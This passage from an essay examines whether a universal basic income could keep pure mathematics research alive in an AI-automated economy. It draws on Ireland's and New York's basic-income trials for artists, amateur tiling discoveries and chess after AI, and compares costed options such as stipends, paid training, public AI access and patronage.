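In the third row, the mathematics adds nothing to public spending, because the government would have paid the same person the same amount if they had done no research. In the past, by contrast, a society that supported a thinker had to do without the work that person could have done as a farmer or a nurse.

The last row shows the limit of the argument. If the government pays a salary on top of the UBI, other people give up goods they could have had, even if no work is lost. Salaries of $48,000 for the 8,000 research mathematicians whom Braverman counts in the United States would cost $384 million a year. That money could instead pay 8,000 people to look after the old, or add $1.42 a year to every adult's UBI. Mathematicians may also want to use AI, and computing power stays scarce in Restrepo's model. If each of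 them used $50,000 of computing power a year, this would cost $400 million a year even if none of them took a salary.

A state could spend the money on other things, but that alone doesn't rule out funding such research. Cohen notes that if relieving misery always came first, nobody could maintain cathedrals "and other creations of inestimable value". But this reply works only if mathematics is valuable in the way a cathedral is, and defenders of neutrality say the government may not assume that.

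The low cost of labour also makes every other hobby cheaper to fund. If no employer needs the birdwatcher either, paying someone $48,000 a year to watch birds costs no more than paying them to prove theorems. Paying that much to all 270 million American adults would cost about $13 trillion a year, or 40% of GDP, so the government would have to choose whom to pay. It could let voters decide, or try to keep many traditions alive, as Dworkin's argument suggests. Choosing mathematics because it is better than birdwatching would be perfectionism, and would raise Gowers's worry about asking the world to indulge the great pleasure of a few.

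Abundance does strengthen the perfectionist's case. Rawls describes, but does not accept, a moderate version of this view, in which excellence should count for more as circumstances improve because it then competes with extra comforts rather than basic needs. Someone who already thinks mathematics has special value can reasonably say that a rich, automated society has little excuse for neglecting it. For anyone else, abundance makes mathematics cheaper to support but gives it no stronger claim to support than chess or birdwatching.

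## Would a basic income be enough to keep pure mathematics going?

A basic income would probably not be enough by itself. A UBI of $12,000 a year would give people who already know some mathematics more time for it, and trials with artists suggest that many would use the time. But it would not pay for the long training that most research requires, or keep seminars and departments open. Amateur mathematics might do better, but subjects that take ten years to learn would shrink without other funding.

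### The mathematician's budget

Someone who wants to do research needs time, training, colleagues, the literature and now also good AI.

| Need | What it costs | Does $12,000 a year buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Rent, food and health care | Partly, and more easily in a shared household |
| Training | $53,000 a year for a funded American doctoral student | No |
| Colleagues | Other people's salaries, rooms and travel | No |
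| Literature | New papers are mostly free online, but many books and older journals are not | Mostly |
| AI | $200 a month for a heavy user | Yes, but it takes a fifth of the money |

The doctoral figure comes from the NSF's current call for graduate research fellowships. For each of three years, a student receives $37,000 to live on and the university receives $16,000 in place of tuition. A UBI is about a third of that stipend and would not cover the university's $16,000. After the doctorate, most researchers take a temporary research job called a postdoc. Syracuse University advertised one in mathematics for 2026 at $62,400, more than five times the UBI, though a single advertisement is only a rough guide.

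A UBI would make such posts cheaper for whoever funds them. A student who received $12,000 from it would need a stipend of only $25,000 to have the same income as now, before the extra tax.

The AI figure is what Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays for OpenAI's Codex, according to Understanding AI. Neckrasov uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts, and he no longer has to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether it is relevant. Collas thinks a doctoral student can now spend an afternoon testing an idea that would once have taken months. Someone who studies alone on a UBI could therefore get further than a self-taught mathematician could have ten years ago.

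Colleagues are harder to replace. Fifty number theorists with basic incomes could meet in a public library for free, but only if they already lived near each other and one of them organised the meetings.

### Ireland's payment to artists

No government has tried a basic income for mathematicians. The closest test is Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts. From August 2022 to February 2026, the government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or €16,900 a year. It chose them by lottery from about 8,000 eligible applicants, as John Baker reports in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts* (2026).

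A control group of 997 artists answered the same surveys every six months, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*. In *What happens when you give artists free money?* (2026), Sanders and Piggott praise the trial's rigour. The government paid participants hundreds of euros for completing surveys, so very few dropped out.

Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) gives the position after two years.

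| October 2024 | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week spent making work | Nearly 24 | 19 |
| Had done no arts work for six months | At most 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Saw low pay as a barrier to working in the arts | 16.8% | 34.3% |
| Had felt depressed or downhearted | 54% | 75% |

Recipients spent 11 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group, including 2.9 hours more on research and experimentation. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to have finished a new work in the previous six months. Part of the gap came from the control group doing less art over time. At the start, only 6% of that group had gone six months without arts work. So part of the money's effect was to keep people from giving up, and a scheme for mathematicians would need to do the same.

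The 11-hour figure may be too high. Recipients cut their work outside the arts by only about three hours a week, so the other eight hours either came out of their free time or were overcounted. The artists reported their own hours, and they knew that good results might save the scheme. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* also lists several things the payment did not affect, including how likely artists were to do unpaid arts work, apply for arts funding or take up a residency.

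The share of recipients who could not afford two or more basic items fell from 56% at the start to nearly 30%, still about twice the rate in the general population. RTÉ reports that artists could not get by on the payment alone. A mathematician with $12,000 and no other income would be worse off than the artists were.

### What the Irish money bought

The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* reports a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, which concluded that each euro of public money brought society €1.39 in benefits. The pilot cost about €72 million after extra tax revenue and savings on other welfare payments.

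| Benefit over the whole pilot | Value |
|---|---|
| Recipients' improved wellbeing | €79.9 million |
| Value of the art to audiences | €16.9 million |
| Extra earnings from art | €21.8 million |
| Lost earnings from other work | −€19.2 million |
| Tax on the change in earnings | €0.9 million |
| Total | €100.4 million |

About 80% of the benefit is thus a monetary value placed on the recipients' wellbeing. Without that value, each euro spent brought 28 cents of benefit. The Adam Smith Institute's *That Irish basic income for artists did not work, no* counts only the €16.9 million for audiences against the €72 million and calls the result a loss.

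That goes too far, because the artists received the €72 million and spent it, and their relief from anxiety is a real benefit. But almost anyone short of money would feel better with another €325 a week, so the wellbeing figure is a reason to give money to poor people and doesn't show that artists should get it before cleaners. The benefit specific to art is mostly the audiences' €16.9 million. The equivalent for pure mathematics would probably be much smaller, since few people would pay to read a new proof.

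Artists can also sell what they make with their extra time. The government says recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, though the yearly figures behind the table imply that art income rose by only about €300 a month. A mathematician who gave up some paid work to prove theorems would also lose income, but could not make it up by selling the theorems.

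### The scheme in 2026

In October 2025 the Irish government announced that the scheme would become permanent. A new lottery picks 2,000 artists to receive €325 a week for three years, but each artist can receive the payment in only three years out of six, according to Hot Press' *New Basic Income for the Arts scheme to kick off* (2026). The scheme costs €34.4 million for a full year, as Casey reports in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (2026).

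The rollout of the basic income scheme for the arts has been slow. More than 10,000 people applied by the May deadline. In *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* (2026), Loughlin reports that only 780 had been approved by mid-October and another 450 by mid-November. By December 4, 1,247 had been approved, and officials were still dealing with the last 16 of 166 appeals. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) reports that some artists will not be paid until 2027 and that rejected applicants have called the process "maddening".

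The delays come from checking who is an artist, which a UBI would not require. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) asks most applicants for three documents showing that they are professionals, such as a grant letter or a tax return. The scheme excludes full-time students, people writing a first book, and people who paint in their spare time and sell at local markets. Although it has no means test and leaves artists free to decide what to make, the guidance states that it is not a universal basic income. The payments are temporary and can reduce an artist's other benefits.

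### A trial at exactly $12,000

New York's version paid 2,400 artists on low incomes $1,000 a month for 18 months, the same monthly amount as the UBI in the earlier examples. Three foundations funded it, and the organisers chose recipients by a lottery that gave better odds to disadvantaged groups. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (Noonan and Woronkowicz, 2026) found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than the control group and 2.4 fewer hours on work unrelated to art.

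This fits a theory by the economist David Throsby. He assumes that artists enjoy their art and take other jobs only to cover their living costs, whereas most economic models assume that people work only for the pay. If someone else covers part of those costs, Throsby's artists use the freed time for art instead of rest. Many mathematicians would probably do the same. In the general cash trials, by contrast, recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure and with other people.

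Recipients' total earnings fell by about $11,600 a year, almost as much as the payment, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of $32,000 to a rise of $9,000. WashU Brown School's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation* describes another evaluation, which found no reduction in other income. The figures for hours are also uncertain, because only 23% of the control group answered the survey, compared with 56% of recipients.

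If the New York figures are right, an extra hour of art cost just under $60. An hour of research costs about the same from the mathematics professor in the earlier example, who earns $120,000 and spends half of a 40-hour week on research. In Ireland, an extra hour of creative practice cost about €30. Paying people a basic income just to get more research would therefore not obviously be good value, especially as the professor is already trained. But if a country has a UBI for other reasons, the extra hours add nothing to its cost.

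### Two amateurs and their professional colleagues

In the 1970s Marjorie Rice, a homemaker with no mathematical training beyond high school, read in *Scientific American* about pentagons that can tile a floor without gaps. Experts had believed that there were only eight types. Rice invented her own notation, worked at home and found four new ones. The magazine's columnist, Martin Gardner, sent her drawings to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematics professor, who checked them and brought them to other mathematicians' attention. By 2015 the list had grown to 15 types, and in 2017 Michaël Rao used a computer to prove that there are no others.

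David Smith, a retired print technician from Yorkshire, made a more famous discovery in November 2022. While playing with shapes, he found a 13-sided tile, now called the hat, that can cover an endless floor but never in a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for such a tile for decades. Smith suspected that he had found one but could not prove it, so he wrote to Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They brought in the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss and Joseph Myers, a software developer with a doctorate in mathematics, and the four published a proof in 2023.

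Each amateur had the original idea but needed trained people to check or prove it. Two of Smith's three co-authors were paid to do research or explain mathematics to the public. The third, Myers, was not, but he had years of university training.

Smith and Rice also had something like a basic income, since Smith was retired and Rice's husband had a job. A scheme for mathematicians that used the Irish test for professionals would have rejected them both. This is one of the better arguments for making the payment universal.

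But a basic income is unlikely to produce many more discoveries like Smith's. Tens of millions of pensioners already have an income and free time, yet such discoveries are still rare enough to make the news. Tiling is also unusually open to amateurs because anyone can cut a shape out of card and try it, which isn't possible in most of modern number theory.

AI both helps and hinders amateur mathematicians. A program such as Lean can check a proof for someone who doesn't know any professors, and an AI model may be able to write the proof. But amateurs now also find it harder to be the first to prove a result. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a warning from Terence Tao that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it". Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. If Smith had posted his tile online in 2026,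 he might have read a proof the next morning without having contributed to it, but he might never have met Kaplan if he had kept the tile to himself.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

People kept playing chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, when a phone could already beat any human. People also kept playing Go after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared millions of moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. The players also tried more new moves of their own rather than just copying the machines.

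The best chess and Go players still earn a living. The 2024 world chess championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million and Google as its main sponsor. Newspapers and large companies sponsor Go tournaments in Japan and South Korea. Chess also gets money from rich enthusiasts and from fans who pay for websites and lessons. Below the top level, many professionals depend on teaching.

The example of chess is good evidence that mathematics would survive as a hobby, but weak evidence that anyone would pay for it. Chess fans want to see one person beat another under pressure, and a spectator who knows the rules can enjoy that. A mathematician may work on one lemma for a year, and perhaps twenty people will be able to follow the result. Mathematics competitions could attract sponsors as chess does, but they test speed on problems that someone has already solved, so the sponsorship would not fund research.

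Chess also starts afresh with every game, and the rules ban help from a computer, so a stronger program elsewhere doesn't spoil a game between two people. But a theorem needs proving only once, so if an AI proves it first, a mathematician who hoped to do so loses that chance.

### Losing the motive

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity, meaning AI, that nobody could defeat. Money was not his problem, so a basic income would not have helped. The worry for mathematics is that many people will have time for research but no longer see the point of it.

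A small experiment suggests that this can happen even with a trivial task. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, with slightly less money for each new one. Some students saw their finished figures lined up on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next. The pay was the same, but the students whose figures were taken apart stopped after about seven on average, compared with about eleven for the others. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem that a model can solve overnight may feel much the same, even though AI doesn't take the proof apart. But a few minutes with Lego is a poor guide to a lifelong interest, and the example of the chess players suggests the opposite.

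Collas distinguishes two meanings of discovery. One is being first, which AI makes harder. The other is a person going from confusion to understanding, which no machine can do for them. Yu Deng, a 2026 Fields medallist, likewise expects the joy of studying mathematics to remain.

They are probably right about people who mainly want to understand, whom a UBI would help most. It would do less for people who want to be first or to contribute something nobody else could. Mathematics has relied on both kinds, and nobody has measured how many people belong to each. The second kind may well include many of those willing to train for ten years.

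Some mathematicians would keep their salaries but lose the part of the work they enjoy. Collas discusses an essay by a young mathematician who fears that the profession will be paid only to label machine-made results as interesting or beautiful. He replies that mathematicians could not keep doing this well, because people develop judgement by doing research and lose it when they stop. If so, whoever pays mathematicians to select and explain AI's results should also pay them to do some research of their own, even if a machine could do it faster.

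### What to add to a basic income

The table compares six additions to the UBI. It assumes everyone already has the UBI, so a $25,000 stipend brings a person up to the $37,000 that the NSF pays. The figure for shared structures is based on an example in which one organiser on the Syracuse salary serves 200 people.

| Addition | Yearly cost per person beyond the UBI | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
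| Stipends by lottery | $25,000 | Unlucky applicants, and amateurs if only professionals may enter |
| Paid doctoral training | $41,000, including the university's $16,000 | Applicants whom the selectors reject |
| Part-time teaching, four courses a year | $12,500 | People who teach badly or live far from a college |
| Public AI access | $2,400 | People without a university post, if it is for academics only |
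| Shared structures | About $300 | People in subjects with no organiser |
| Private patronage | Nothing for taxpayers | Anyone whose work the patron doesn't care about |

A lottery spares officials from deciding whose mathematics is best, which should appeal to anyone who wants the state to stay neutral. The public may not like a lottery, though. When the Irish government consulted on its scheme, 47% of the 17,000 responses favoured choosing artists by need, 37.5% by track record and 14% at random. Officials would also have to decide who may enter, and AI makes that harder in mathematics, because submitting a correct proof of a new theorem no longer shows that the applicant can prove one without AI. An interview about the applicant's work would be a better test, but it costs more.

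Paid training fills the largest gap that a UBI leaves, but it is selective at present. The NSF (2026) awarded 2,500 graduate fellowships across all the sciences to nearly 14,000 applicants, turning down more than four in five, and it expects to make only about 1,500 awards in its current call. Training enough people to keep pure mathematics going might not be expensive, though. The smallest of the earlier scenarios needed about 700 new doctorates a year worldwide. At $41,000 a year for five years each, these would cost about $144 million a year, less than the NSF's mathematics division alone has been spending.

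Teaching is the cheapest way to top up a UBI, because students pay for it. AAUP's *Preliminary 2025-26 Faculty Compensation Survey Results* gives a median starting rate of $3,121 a course for part-time staff at American colleges. Four courses would roughly double a $12,000 income but take up much of the time the UBI had freed. A full salary would avoid this but cost much more. New York employed artists at $65,000 a year for two years. The Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts* reports that 86% of those surveyed said they could meet their basic needs. If one in seven could not manage on $65,000, few people in New York could do research on $12,000 alone.

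Publicly funded computing would help mathematicians who can't afford the best AI. In September 2026 the Montreal number theorist Dimitris Koukoulopoulos argued for it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on Tao's blog. CERN is the European physics laboratory that runs particle accelerators too expensive for any one university, and Koukoulopoulos wants governments to fund advanced AI for academic research in a similar way. Such a project would be too expensive to justify for mathematics alone, but other sciences could share it. For everyday use, subscriptions at $200 a month for America's 8,000 or so research mathematicians would cost only about $19 million a year. Opening the service to amateurs would cost more, but people like Smith, who have no university behind them, have the most to gain from it.

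Collas argues that funders should support "the structure, not the project and not the individual", by which he means education, the libraries of checked proofs, the bodies that test AI companies' claims and the people who keep them running. This would suit a country with a UBI well, because a UBI supports individuals but can't create the things they share. However, funders can count papers and students, but can hardly tell a useful structure from one that merely has a good organiser. Shared structures such as seminars also don't help people who can't afford to live near them.

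Patrons can start paying sooner than governments, but they can also stop quickly. The New York foundations stopped paying after 18 months, as planned. AI companies are the obvious patrons for mathematics now. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists free access to its models, which Collas calls "dependency at scale" because the company can withdraw it at any time. The companies also have a reason to pay mathematicians directly. Collas reports that models trained on published papers alone did less well than the companies hoped, so they commissioned new mathematical writing for training. But such money goes to work that improves a model, and people who rely on it may hesitate to criticise the company. A gift that the donor can't take back would reduce both problems. At a return of 4%, an independent fund of $1 billion could pay 1,600 stipends of $25,000 a year, and its trustees could give some of them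 to people whose mathematics is of no use to an AI company.
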